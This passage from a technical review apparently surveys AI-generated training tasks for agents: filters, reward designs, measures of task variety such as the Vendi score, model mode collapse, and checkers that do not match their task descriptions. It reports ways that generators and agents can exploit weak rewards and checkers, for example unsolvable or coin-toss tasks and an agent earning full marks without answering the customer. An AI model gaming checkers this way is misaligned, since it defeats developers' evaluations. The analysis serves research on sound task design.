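Filters that run the code prevent some failures. Pu and colleagues found that a strict filter kept training stable under all three reward combinations they tried with it. They then let through varying fractions of the programs it rejected. At 5%, the solver's agreement with itself began to diverge from its accuracy in training, though its test accuracy hardly changed. As the fraction rose from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 65% to 0.4%. A broader average over several kinds of test still looked normal at 40%, so a team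 watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

Running a program twice is a weak test of consistency. If a program has two equally likely outputs, two runs agree half the time, while ten runs all agree only about once in 500 tries. Repetition also can't catch a program that consistently gives the wrong answer. GPT-5.4 judged that 35 of 79 EvoEnv programs contained bugs, even though all 79 had passed every automatic check.

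A judge can catch some buggy programs. In EvoEnv, the model being trained reviews each program three times, and one objection is enough to reject it. This rule caught 88% of the bugs that GPT-5.4 had found, while a single review caught 34%. These figures exclude bugs that both models missed. Shi and colleagues expect a later filter, which keeps only programs with a success rate above 0 and below 1, to remove buggy programs that the reviews miss. It will remove programs that nobody can pass, but a program that is wrong on only some instances can still have a success rate in that range.

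EvoEnv doesn't use the reviews to reward the generator, so the generator has no direct incentive to fool the reviewer. Bailey and colleagues do include a judge's score in the reward. Their judge, a fixed copy of the original model, rates how relevant and how clearly stated each theorem is. It kept the generator from drifting towards long "or" statements over about 200 rounds and raised the projected final share of proved theorems from 65.5% to 67.1%. The judge relied on human help, because the researchers had read generated theorems in a long trial run and adjusted its instructions to penalise the flaws they saw.

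Showing the generator unsolved theorems made a bigger difference. Without a judge, training was substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the original theorems if the generator saw unsolved theorems, and no better if it didn't.

*CompassPlay* ties the generator's reward to a reference set of outside problems. In its coding experiment, the reference set was 32 mathematics problems that the generator never saw. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher on coding and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than with the reward from *Absolute Zero*. The mathematics gain is about as large as the variation between runs, and with equal computing time both gains shrink to less than one point. In the Lean experiment, where the generator could see the reference set, multiplying the reward by a novelty score brought copying below 0.5%. Rewarding novelty alone also stopped the copying, but the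 solver proved fewer theorems than with a plain difficulty reward.

The most direct approach is to train a copy of the solver on a batch of generated tasks and reward the generator for the improvement on outside problems:

reward = accuracy after training − accuracy before training.

SOAR rewards a generator when training on its batch of tasks helps the model, so a batch of coin tosses would earn nothing on average. *CompassPlay* re-implemented SOAR for comparison. Twenty steps of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours, while 200 steps of *CompassPlay* took 95. All 64 tasks in a SOAR batch also received the same reward, so the reward didn't show which tasks had helped.

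## Measuring the variety of generated tasks

EvoEnv's novelty bonus compares each new program with the most similar earlier one. This discourages immediate repeats but doesn't show how many kinds of task the finished collection contains. In OMNI-EPIC's 200-iteration run, for example, one group of tasks has the robot retrieve an object and bring it back in different settings, including outdoors, in connected rooms, and on two levels joined by a ramp. Faldor and colleagues see these as useful variations that could make an agent more adaptable, but someone who wanted a robot with many different skills might count them as one task.

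Variety has three components: the number of categories, how evenly the items fall into them, and how different the categories are from each other. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) take these components from earlier work outside computing. A collection with 20 kinds of task may still devote half its tasks to one of them. Even if the tasks are spread evenly, all 20 kinds may involve pushing boxes.

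### Duplicates, coverage and average distance

The simplest measure is the share of tasks that duplicate another. For the 1,000 applications in Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues looked for functions with the same code structure in different environments and found a duplicate rate of 0.0%. They also divided the number of tool names that two environments share by the number that appear in either, and got 0.004. These figures rule out copying, but environments can still be similar. For example, two shops can have the same rules for cancelling an order and use different names for everything.

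Embeddings can detect such rewording, but the result depends on the embedding model and the similarity threshold for duplicates. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) had GPT-5-mini generate 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging. One embedding model classified 4% of the last 250 ideas as near-duplicates of the first 250, while another classified 0.8% as near-duplicates at the same threshold.

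Coverage measures how many items on a list of categories, skills or tools appear in at least one task. Li and colleagues note in their survey of environment engineering that builders of tool environments often track which types of tool and combinations of calls their tasks use. One system, AutoForge, takes random walks through a graph of tool dependencies so that its tasks require varied sequences of calls. Coverage is easy to interpret, but a category with one task counts as much as a category with a hundred.

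Average pairwise distance is the mean of 1 minus the similarity over all pairs of tasks. Wang and colleagues report 0.34 for environments written by GPT-5, 0.31 for those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for those by an open Qwen model, and conclude that the variety comes from their pipeline rather than the model. They also found that embedding diversity stayed stable as the collection grew to 1,000, and infer that new environments kept adding new content. If they used the same average there, the inference is weak, because the average can stay stable even when new tasks repeat old ones. A generator that kept producing the same 20 unrelated kinds of task would have an average distance of about 0.95 after both 1,000 and 10,000 tasks. The steady rise in their count of topics is better evidence that new environments added new content.

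Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures on datasets in which they varied one component of diversity at a time, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly. They advise against using average pairwise distance, the most common choice in practice. Its correlation with the correct ranking was only about half as high on Wikipedia sentences as on simulated data. Graph Entropy, which treats the embeddings as a network, performed best overall, and they recommend the Vendi score as the next choice.

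### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) adapts an idea from ecology, where researchers express the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. For n tasks, the calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of tasks, with 1 for identical tasks and 0 for tasks that have nothing in common. This gives an n × n matrix K.
2. Divide K by n and find its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on. They add up to 1, and each gives the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction.
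3. Take the exponential of their entropy,

VS = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

Suppose 1,000 tasks form 20 clusters of 50, where tasks in the same cluster are identical and tasks in different clusters have nothing in common. The matrix then has 20 eigenvalues above zero, each equal to one cluster's share of the tasks, 1/20. The entropy is ln 20, so the score is 20.

Now suppose that half the tasks fall in one cluster and the rest are spread evenly over the other 19. One eigenvalue is 1/2 and the other 19 are 1/38 each. The entropy is

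½ ln 2 + ½ ln 38 = ½ ln 76,

and the score is √76, or about 8.7. The table compares these collections with one in which every task is different. The last column repeats the calculation with a similarity of 0.7 between different tasks instead of 0.

| 1,000 tasks | Kinds of task | Average distance | Vendi score | Vendi score if different tasks have similarity 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 14.6 |
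| 20 equal clusters | 20 | 0.95 | 20 | 4.2 |
| Half in one cluster, the rest over 19 | 20 | 0.74 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

The average distance between tasks is almost the same for a collection with 20 kinds of task as for one with 1,000. The Vendi score distinguishes the two, but it also falls when a collection gains repeats. For example, if a collection has 20 equal clusters of about 26 tasks each and the generator adds 474 copies of one task, the score falls from 20 to 8.7, although every kind of task is still there. The drop matters if the agent practises every task equally often, but it matters less if the agent's curriculum draws evenly from the clusters.

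*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family with different sensitivities to rare items:

VS_q = (Σᵢ λᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where the order q can be any non-negative number and the original score is the limit at q = 1. For the uneven collection, order 0 gives 20, order 2 gives 3.8, and the score approaches 2 as the order increases. A developer looking for rare skills would want a low order, while a developer worried that one kind of task dominates training would want a high one.

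The last column shows why a Vendi score is hard to read as a literal count of different tasks. Tasks generated from one prompt share a format and much of their vocabulary, so even very different ones can have similar embeddings. If every pair has a similarity of 0.7, 1,000 different tasks score only 14.6. The three collections still rank in the same order, so the score is useful for comparing collections of the same size with the same embedding model.

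A variety score is also easier to interpret alongside scores for other batches from the same generator. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to write environments as Python programs and to solve them. For batches of 24 environments, the variety score was 1.0 when all 24 were copies, 14.8 to 16.5 when they came from a single domain, and 21.3 when the batch was mixed.

### OMNI-EPIC's map of tasks

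Faldor and colleagues measured variety by cell coverage. They reduced the embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They then divided this two-dimensional space into a grid and counted the cells with at least one task.

They ran three versions of the system three times each: the full system, one without the archive, and one without the judgements of interestingness. As in the 200-iteration run, they trained no agents. The full system filled more cells than either reduced version, and this held for grids with different cell sizes.

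Faldor and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant (p < 0.05) on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the rankings of the runs. With three runs in each group, there are only 20 possible rankings, so an exact test on the final counts can't give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of the full system comes out ahead. The reported value may come from an approximation designed for larger samples. The direction of the result is plausible, but it rests on only three runs per group.

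A two-dimensional map also puts tasks in the same cell when they differ only in directions the map leaves out, and those directions can hold much of the variation. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined metaphors written by language models, using the same embedding model as Faldor and colleagues. Two principal components captured only 25% to 41% of the variance, and 60 to 110 were needed to reach 90%. The share may be different for robot tasks.

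The map can exaggerate variety too. Two nearly identical tasks on either side of a grid line fill two cells, and a cell with one task counts the same as a cell with fifty. Faldor and colleagues also fitted the map to the tasks of all three systems together, so adding a fourth system could change the coverage of the original three.

### What the agent has to do

Similar code can call for very different behaviour. In an example from Faldor and colleagues, a robot has to hit a moving target with a ball in one task and steer the ball around the target without touching it in another. Only the reward function differs, so the embeddings of the two tasks may well be close. The same policy can also solve two tasks with different code, for example when a generator changes only the story, colours and names.

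*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem for mathematics questions. A coding model writes a short Python program that solves each question, using neutral variable names instead of names like "apples" or "chickens". The method then compares embeddings of the programs instead of the questions. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can become almost the same program, so the method treats them as practice in the same skill.

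Because this measure compares solutions, it comes closer to what the solver must learn. However, it works only where a program can express the solution. For software agents, a similar measure might compare the tool calls in successful attempts. A more direct test would be to train a policy on one task and check whether it can already solve another. This would take a lot of compute for a thousand tasks, which form 499,500 pairs, but a sample of pairs might be enough.

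### Repetition within and between models

Mode collapse is a generator's tendency to return to a few kinds of output when many are possible. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested language models for it with 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, at settings that allow considerable randomness. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8. Responses to unrelated requests had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2.

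Different models also produced similar outputs, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between pairs of models. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the metaphors formed two main groups on a two-dimensional map, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that responses to unrelated requests set too low a baseline for similarity, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a style. Their baseline was pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they do show some repetition, but much of their measured similarity comes from answering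 the same request.

They also counted the ideas in 750 metaphors about time from 15 more recent models. Of these, 80.5% used a river, and the weaver was only one of many less common images. Newer models therefore still lack variety, even if the original description of the problem was inaccurate. Neither study has a human baseline, which matters because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. More recently, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) reported that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite included a lighthouse in half of 20,000 stories when asked simply to write a story, which is harder to explain as ordinary human taste.

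*SPADE* provides more direct evidence about training environments than metaphors and stories do. Its generator normally receives documents from a large text collection as inspiration, and without them it ended up producing only a single family of tasks. Liu and colleagues also measured a fixed pool of environments made in advance and found a Vendi score of 0.12 per environment. The mixed batches of 24 work out to 0.89, but these figures aren't directly comparable if the pool has more than 24 environments, because the score per environment tends to fall as a collection grows.

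### Repetition over a long run

A generator can produce a varied batch each time and still repeat itself from one batch to the next. Lingo and Chhajer asked GPT-5-mini for five items at a time in 200 separate conversations, so the model never saw its earlier answers. When they compared the last 50 batches with the first 50, the share of near-duplicates was 4% for packaging ideas, 8.4% for creative writing prompts and 34% for exam questions in biology and computer science. The exam questions are probably the closest of the three to training tasks, because both need definite answers.

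The same problem can arise when a generator is being trained. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, and this penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But when Li, He and colleagues had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds, the share it judged equivalent rose from 71% to 84%.

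Developers can check whether a generator is still producing new kinds of task with a saturation curve, which plots the variety of everything generated so far against the number of tasks. If a generator has only 20 equally common kinds of task, the Vendi score rises quickly towards 20 and then levels off. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) tracks how much each new batch of programs adds to the score. The cumulative gain kept increasing, which would not happen if the generator added only near-copies. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) also found that the Vendi score of its task archive rose steadily. Both curves depend on embeddings, so they could also rise if a generator found new wording for the same skills.

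### Archives, steering and outside material

One remedy is to reject any task that is too similar to an archived one. Lingo and Chhajer rejected items with a similarity above 0.85 to any earlier item, and the share of late near-duplicates fell to zero. This result was almost guaranteed, because they used the same threshold and embedding model to define a near-duplicate. Filtering also doesn't supply new ideas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a version that relied on filters had to reject 30.1% of the packaging ideas as duplicates.

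Steering the generator reduced the rejection rate to 11.0%. Before each batch, the program rewrote the prompt to list recent ideas, overcrowded topics and neglected categories. It also rotated through four strategies, such as imagining a designer from another industry. Lingo and Chhajer report that steering also produced more clusters of ideas, but that result is less certain. Unfiltered generation gave 2, 14 and 17 clusters in three runs, and it produced more clusters than the full method when they allowed smaller clusters.

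R-Diverse keeps an archive of earlier questions and lowers the generator's reward for questions that resemble them. The share of questions that repeated earlier ones fell from 59% to 53% over the run. The solver, built on Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 52.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.6% without the archive and its penalty, and 50.5% with the archive but without the comparison of solution programs.

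Outside sources give the generator new material. *Agent World Model* uses a list of popular websites, and *SPADE* draws on 15,000 documents about mathematics and science. When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from *SPADE*, the trained agent's average score over eight benchmarks fell from 58.3 to 53.5. Removing the generator's memory of earlier environments lowered it to 53.2. They compared the best checkpoint from each version, and these checkpoints came from different points in training, so the differences may not be due entirely to variety.

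Rewording the prompt takes less effort, but its effects are easy to overestimate. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, the effective rank of the embeddings, a measure closely related to the Vendi score, rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The most common idea became less dominant, so the new prompt did have some effect on the ideas, but far less than the rise in effective rank suggests.

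Using several models is another remedy, though Jiang and colleagues warn that it may add little if the models have similar training. Wang and colleagues tested their three generators separately and found similar average distances, but this doesn't show how much the generators' environments overlap. Suppose two generators each produce 20 equal clusters of tasks. An even mixture of their output would have a Vendi score of 20 if they produce the same clusters and 40 if they have none in common.

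## Which tasks language models tend to propose, and why

A variety score measures how much tasks differ from one another, not what they are about, so a collection of household tasks could score well without including any that require a robot to handle cloth. For three of the systems described earlier (Agent World Model, RoboGen and GenSim), researchers have published enough of the output to show what the models proposed and what they left out.

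### What three collections contain

For Agent World Model, Wang and colleagues list a random sample of 100 of their 1,000 applications. About 21 are real products or companies, such as Gmail, Salesforce and AT&T. The rest are inventions with names like "FlowPay Subscription Billing Engine". Sorting some of the sample by name gives these counts:

| Subject | Applications out of 100 | Examples |
|---|---|---|
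| Food and restaurants | 9 | OpenTable, GhostKitchenOS |
| Pets | 6 | PawSitter, TailCart |
| Vehicles | 6 | Fleetio, AutoCareLane |
| Education | 6 | ClassTrack, TutorLane |
| Volunteering, donations and mutual aid | 6 | VolunteerGrid, GiveStream |
| Health care for people | 2 | ClinicConnect, TeleVisit360 |
| Weather, flights or government services | 0 | |

Three of the six pet applications are pet-sitting networks. A possible seventh, VetConnect Telehealth Hub, could be for animals or for veterans.

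The pipeline's rules explain some of this. The prompt lists pet services and health care among more than two dozen categories to cover. It also lists weather, but if weather services made up 4% of the collection, a random sample of 100 would have less than a 2% chance of containing none. The filter that keeps only applications with editable records may have removed them, because people mostly just look up the weather. The prompt also excludes news sites, encyclopedias and search engines. Since every task starts after login, agents get no direct practice at controlling who may see or change what.

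The RoboGen paper, by Wang and colleagues, lists 155 tasks that involve handling objects. Twenty-two of the first 67 have "open" or "close" in their names. These 67 tasks involve 19 kinds of object, 12 of which have exactly four tasks each. The kettle's four, for example, are to fill it, pour from it, open its lid and lift it by the handle. One of the 67 has the robot mime washing its hands to demonstrate good hygiene, but none involves wiping a surface, sweeping a floor or making a bed.

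GenSim's tasks all take place on a table, and nearly all consist of picking things up and putting them down. Wang and colleagues grouped the programs by their embeddings and found six clusters, including one for rope and one for building structures. They report that "color-coordinated" tasks were common, while tasks with rope or piles of small objects were rare. Some tasks differ only in name, such as "color-linked-ball-bowl-ordering" and "colored-bowl-ball-sorting". The researchers also left out some complicated tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi, to improve success rates, so both they and GPT-4 narrowed the collection.

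Such patterns could come from the text a model first learned from, later training on people's preferences, the prompt, or the objects and tools in the simulator. No experiment on training environments seems to have separated these causes. Most of the evidence comes from other kinds of model-written text or from researchers' informal observations.

### What people write about

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, so it learns how often people write about an activity, which may differ from how often they do it. Two of RoboGen's three clock tasks are to change the time at the start and end of daylight saving. People make these changes only twice a year but write about them a lot. This is only weak evidence, because there isn't much else a robot can do with a clock.

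The difference matters because some researchers use models in place of surveys. *Towards Generalist Robots* (2023), an early proposal for generating robot simulations, suggests asking a model for the ten tasks people most want from a household robot. *RoboCasa* (2024), a kitchen simulation, aims to reflect the "ecological statistics" of real households, meaning roughly what people do there and how often. GPT-4 first listed common kitchen activities, and then GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 proposed tasks for each. People removed or corrected the illogical tasks, leaving 75 task outlines. This review wouldn't catch common chores that the models had left out.

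To isolate the effect of pretraining text, researchers could count how often each activity appears in a model's proposals, in its pretraining text and in a record of what people do. If the proposals matched the text where the text and the record differed, the text would be the likely cause. *VirtualHome* (2018) collected descriptions of typical household activities from members of the public, which could serve as a partial record. Those are still written descriptions, so diaries of how people spend their time would be better. No one appears to have made this comparison for agents' tasks.

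### Preference training and typical answers

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on people's ratings of its responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. They write the reward for response y to request x as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x),

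where r_true is the response's real quality, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the model gave it before preference training, and ε is noise. If α is above zero, a more predictable response earns a higher reward at the same quality.

Preference training maximises this reward, minus a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The best solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

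When several responses are equally good, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only the power γ changes their relative chances. Suppose the original model proposes opening a drawer 50% of the time, stacking plates 30% and untangling a cable 20%, and all three tasks are equally useful. If γ is 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had judged equally correct. They checked whether the more predictable response in each pair got a higher rating for helpfulness. They estimated α at 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's, both clearly above zero. But the more predictable of two equally correct responses may also be clearer, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability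 of the whole response, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Other researchers have found that models lose variety at different stages of training. In a study described in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), fine-tuning on example responses preserved variety and preference training then reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that the stage with the largest loss depends on the model family, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match. Example responses can also introduce a habit directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports that researchers traced the lighthouse cliché mentioned earlier to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data.

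Whatever their cause, these preferences can be very strong. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. In some cases, the models' scores made one option over a million times as likely as another at a temperature of 1. RoboGen generates task proposals at a temperature of 0.8 to 1, which would do little to counter a preference that strong.

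The cleanest test would be to give the same proposal prompt to versions of one model saved before and after preference training, then compare the tasks they propose. Zhang and colleagues ran a related test that changed the prompt instead. When they asked models to name an American state, the models mostly named a few, such as California and Texas. When they asked for several states with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's average probabilities were close to the states' frequencies in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The model had apparently kept the wider distribution but didn't draw from it when asked for a single answer.

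Verbalized sampling is a prompting method that asks a model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, it recovered 66.8% of the variety the model had before preference training. A task generator could just as easily use it by asking for five tasks with their probabilities. But even if the method worked perfectly, it would only restore the balance of the pretraining text, including any gap between what people write about and what they do.

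### Seeds, examples and instructions

GenSim keeps accepted tasks in a library and uses them as examples when GPT-4 proposes new ones. Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to propose the kinds of task already most common in the library, especially without the filter that rejects uninteresting tasks. They don't say how large this effect was.

GPT-4's prompt also included the sentence "Tasks that have more colors and shapes are interesting", which may be the simplest explanation for why so many of the tasks were colour-coordinated. Researchers could easily test this by deleting the sentence, generating another 120 tasks and counting the colour-coordinated ones again.

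A filter that favours familiar items can have the opposite effect to GenSim's. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) simulated models that learn repeatedly from their own output, with a filter that keeps the samples closest to a limited reference set. When each round of samples replaced the last, the rarest group vanished at two of the three sample sizes and almost vanished at the third. When earlier samples were kept, as they are in a task library, the rarest group shrank more slowly. The result suggests a risk with such filters but doesn't measure GenSim's behaviour, because the simulated models were simple statistical ones and GPT-4 isn't retrained on GenSim's library.

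Seed tasks only partly determine what a model proposes. None of OMNI-EPIC's three seed tasks has moving objects, yet Faldor and colleagues found many later tasks with moving platforms, buttons and levers. Other parts of the prompt may have encouraged these features. Researchers could measure the influence of seeds by running the same system from several unrelated seed sets. If the resulting task collections became more alike as they grew, their shared content would have to come from the model, the instructions or the simulator.

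### Objects and tools in the simulator

RoboGen usually prompts GPT-4 for tasks that use one object at a time, and gives it a list of the object's moving parts. This probably explains why there are four tasks per object and why so many involve lids and doors. *Gen2Sim* (2023) similarly fills a scene with randomly chosen objects, then prompts a model for meaningful tasks.

GenSim2 sets stricter limits. Hua and colleagues tell the model that the simulator can't handle soft objects and that the robot can make only one simple motion. The model must also choose from five success criteria: that something is open, that something is closed, or one of three distances involving objects or the gripper. These rules exclude folding a towel, however often it appears in the pretraining text.

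A direct test of how the available objects affect the tasks a model proposes would change only the objects and keep the model and the rest of the prompt the same. The nearest published comparison is between RoboGen and GenSim. The average similarity between task descriptions was 0.165 for RoboGen and 0.288 for GenSim, where a lower score means more varied tasks. RoboGen attributes part of the difference to GenSim's small set of objects, but the two systems also use different prompts and robot motions. Four benchmarks designed by people scored between 0.194 and 0.263, so a narrow range of tasks isn't unique to language models.

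A model's general knowledge of an object can also conflict with the version in the simulator. For example, GPT-4 proposed loading paper into a printer, but the simulated printer had no movable tray. Problems with the scene, including missing functions like this one, spoiled 13 of RoboGen's 155 tasks.

### Resemblance to benchmarks and training data

A generated task that closely resembles an existing benchmark adds little new. If researchers train an agent on such tasks and then test it on that benchmark, the score may overstate how well the agent handles unfamiliar tasks.

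GenSim is vulnerable to this problem because its seed tasks and some of its test tasks come from the same benchmark, Ravens. GPT-4 reinvented "put-block-in-bowl", a Ravens-type task, under names such as "color-coordinated-ball-insertion-in-bowls". Wang and colleagues also used embeddings to select related tasks for their experiment on unseen tasks. The experiment therefore tests transfer between similar tasks, which is useful but easier than transfer to arbitrary ones.

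EnvScaler builds software environments from existing sets of tasks, and the Agent World Model paper suggests that these tasks may overlap with τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In the paper's comparison, training in EnvScaler's environments raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench from 26.4% to 39.4% but lowered its score on BFCLv3, a test of calling software functions, from 53.8 to 36.8.

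That explanation is plausible, but it comes from a competing system's developers, and differences in training could produce the same pattern. A better check would be to remove the training tasks most similar to each test task, train again and see how much of the gain remained. Agent World Model wasn't built around a benchmark, but it also shares subjects with τ²-bench, which covers airlines, shops and telephone companies.

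It is harder to check whether tasks resemble a model's training data, because developers rarely publish that data. Faldor and colleagues say they cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble ones in its models' training data, but they argue that such environments would still be useful for open-endedness. They also searched online and did not find the same environments, and they expect that longer runs could keep producing new ones.

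The first reply is convincing about training, since a familiar game can still teach a skill to a robot that has never played it. It doesn't support the stronger hope that the system will keep inventing new kinds of task forever. An online search can find copies but may miss an old idea with new objects and a new story. The claim about longer runs is, by their own account, a hypothesis.

### Why human bias can be useful

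Human preferences can also help by steering a generator away from the endless trivial tasks that Faldor and colleagues warn about. Few people would write about rewarding a robot for standing 3.7 metres from a randomly placed cube, so a model trained on human writing is unlikely to begin by proposing such a task.

The evidence for this benefit is indirect. In the earlier comparison of OMNI-EPIC with and without judgements of interestingness, both versions used a language model to propose tasks, so both drew on what it had learned from human writing. The experiment therefore tested only the value of asking for interesting tasks and filtering out dull ones. Testing the value of human writing itself would require a generator that had never learned from it, such as one that assembles valid programs at random.

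Some skew is also desirable if it matches the work an agent will do. An office assistant will use calendars far more often than pet-sitting networks, so training on the two equally often would waste practice. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* defines mode collapse as output that is more repetitive than a chosen target. For a household robot, a sensible target would be the chores people want done, weighted by how often they come up.

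## Comparing success checkers with task descriptions and human judgement

Even a collection of exactly the tasks people want can train an agent badly if its checkers accept the wrong results. GenSim acknowledges that its three pass rates do not detect misaligned instructions, and the pyramids with two empty places are an example. Finding such a mismatch requires a second judgement from a person or another checker.

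In OMNI-EPIC's 50-participant user study, Faldor and colleagues found that people's verdicts on whether agents had succeeded matched the generated checkers' verdicts 72.7% of the time. This figure doesn't distinguish between cases where the checker wrongly passed an agent, cases where it wrongly failed one, and cases where people and the model interpreted a vague description differently.

Some of the agreement could also be chance. In the run described earlier, the checkers passed 16 of 22 tasks. A participant who approved all 22 without looking would have agreed with the checkers 16 times, which is also 72.7%. The study may have used a different mix of attempts, but the example shows why researchers often prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

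κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), with p_e = p_V p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, p_V and p_L are the shares of attempts that the two judges pass, and p_e is the agreement expected if they judged independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. An agreement of 72.7% gives a kappa of 0 for the participant who approves everything, 0.31 if both judges pass 16 of the 22 attempts, and 0.45 if both pass exactly half.

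### How the words and the code come apart

A checker may fail to test something that the task requires. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the official checkers of six agent benchmarks. One checker, for a data-processing task, compares five totals but does not check which customer each transaction belongs to. It gives full marks to a result that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer".

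A checker can also enforce a rule that isn't in the task. In an airline task from τ²-bench, a customer asks for a basic-economy booking that uses her whole free baggage allowance, which is one bag under the airline's policy. The agent serving her can read that policy, but the coding agent that wrote the task's checker could not. The coding agent saw that no basic-economy passenger in the existing bookings had a bag, so it wrote a checker that required zero bags and rejected the correct booking. Enforcing an unstated rule can still be fair. For example, a refund task may not mention that the customer has to confirm the refund first, because company policy covers it. Checking for that confirmation is fair if the agent has the policy.

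Other tasks have goals that nobody can reach. On one generated shopping site in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, the agent has to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse costs $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changes the page but not the cart, and the checker requires an order status that no button can set.

In some tasks, the success condition already holds at the start. Zhang and colleagues found 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench whose reference solution changes nothing in the database, presumably because the agent should refuse the request. In 23 of these tasks, the score depends only on the final state of the database, so an agent that never answers the customer gets full marks.

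The last kind of mismatch comes from the evidence a checker uses. A checker usually runs after the attempt, using whatever is left behind. If it receives only the final database, it can't verify that the agent warned the customer about a fee. It may also rely on weak evidence when better evidence is available. In a banking task, one generated checker accepted a mention of the customer's date of birth in the conversation as proof of an identity check, although the database had no record of one.

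Sometimes the data supplied with a task isn't enough to distinguish a good solution from a bad one. In a scientific task from the same study, the agent writes a program that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals, but the task supplies only recordings of an undamaged plate. One generated checker used only those recordings, which contain no damage to locate, so it passed a placeholder that always answered with the centre of the plate. A checker from a different set-up altered the signals to imitate damage at three known points, and it rejected the placeholder.

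### Can anyone complete the task?

The finding that agents could carry out only 48.6% of the tasks in unchecked web environments comes from 500 model-written sites covering six fields, including banking, education and health care. For each task, a program searched for a sequence of actions, up to a fixed length, that led to a state s with

C(s) = 1,

where C is the task's own checker. If the search found no such sequence, the task counted as infeasible. The average site had 12.4 defects, and 4.9 of them blocked a task.

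The researchers then repaired the sites before any agent trained on them. Ordinary code checked for broken links and invalid database fields, and four GPT-4 agents checked for faults in structure, content, consistency and feasibility. A scheduler ranked the reported faults by severity and by how many others depended on them, and the system rechecked the affected pages after each repair. The share of feasible tasks rose to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% with the code checks alone, and blocking defects fell to 0.7 per site.

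The search program guided the repairs and also produced the final score, so the repairs might have fit that program's errors. To test this, the researchers sampled 720 tasks from 120 repaired sites. A second search program, which they wrote separately, found 92.9% of the tasks feasible. They also replayed 240 tasks by hand and judged 91.7% of them executable. These checks were independent of the repair software, but the researchers carried them out themselves.

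None of these figures shows that a checker matches its description. The mouse task would count as feasible if the checker accepted an order for any mouse. In the same study, people completed 36.9% of the raw tasks and 91.4% of the repaired ones. This is closer to a test of the wording because a person starts from the instruction. If the tasks' own checkers scored those attempts, the higher rate is good evidence that the repaired tasks' checkers don't enforce requirements missing from the descriptions. It is weak evidence that they check everything the descriptions ask for, because a careful person meets those requirements even if they aren't checked.

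Repair also improved training. The researchers trained a policy with fewer than 10 million parameters and tested it on three human-built benchmarks. Compared with training on raw sites, the full method raised the success rate from 12.4% to 18.6% on a subset of WebArena, from 29.6% to 43.8% on WebShop and from 38.9% to 55.4% on MiniWoB++. Part of that gain came from extra rewards for partial progress. With a reward only at the end of each task, training on repaired sites reached 14.7%, 37.2% and 48.5%, and the WebArena gain over raw sites was within the margin of error.

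In a separate experiment, the researchers reintroduced one kind of fault at a time into repaired sites. Faults that made a task impossible, such as a missing submit button, lowered the agent's success rate the most, although content errors were more common. A developer who counts faults without checking which ones block tasks could therefore spend most of the repair effort on the least harmful kind.

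### Generated checkers are strict, official ones lenient

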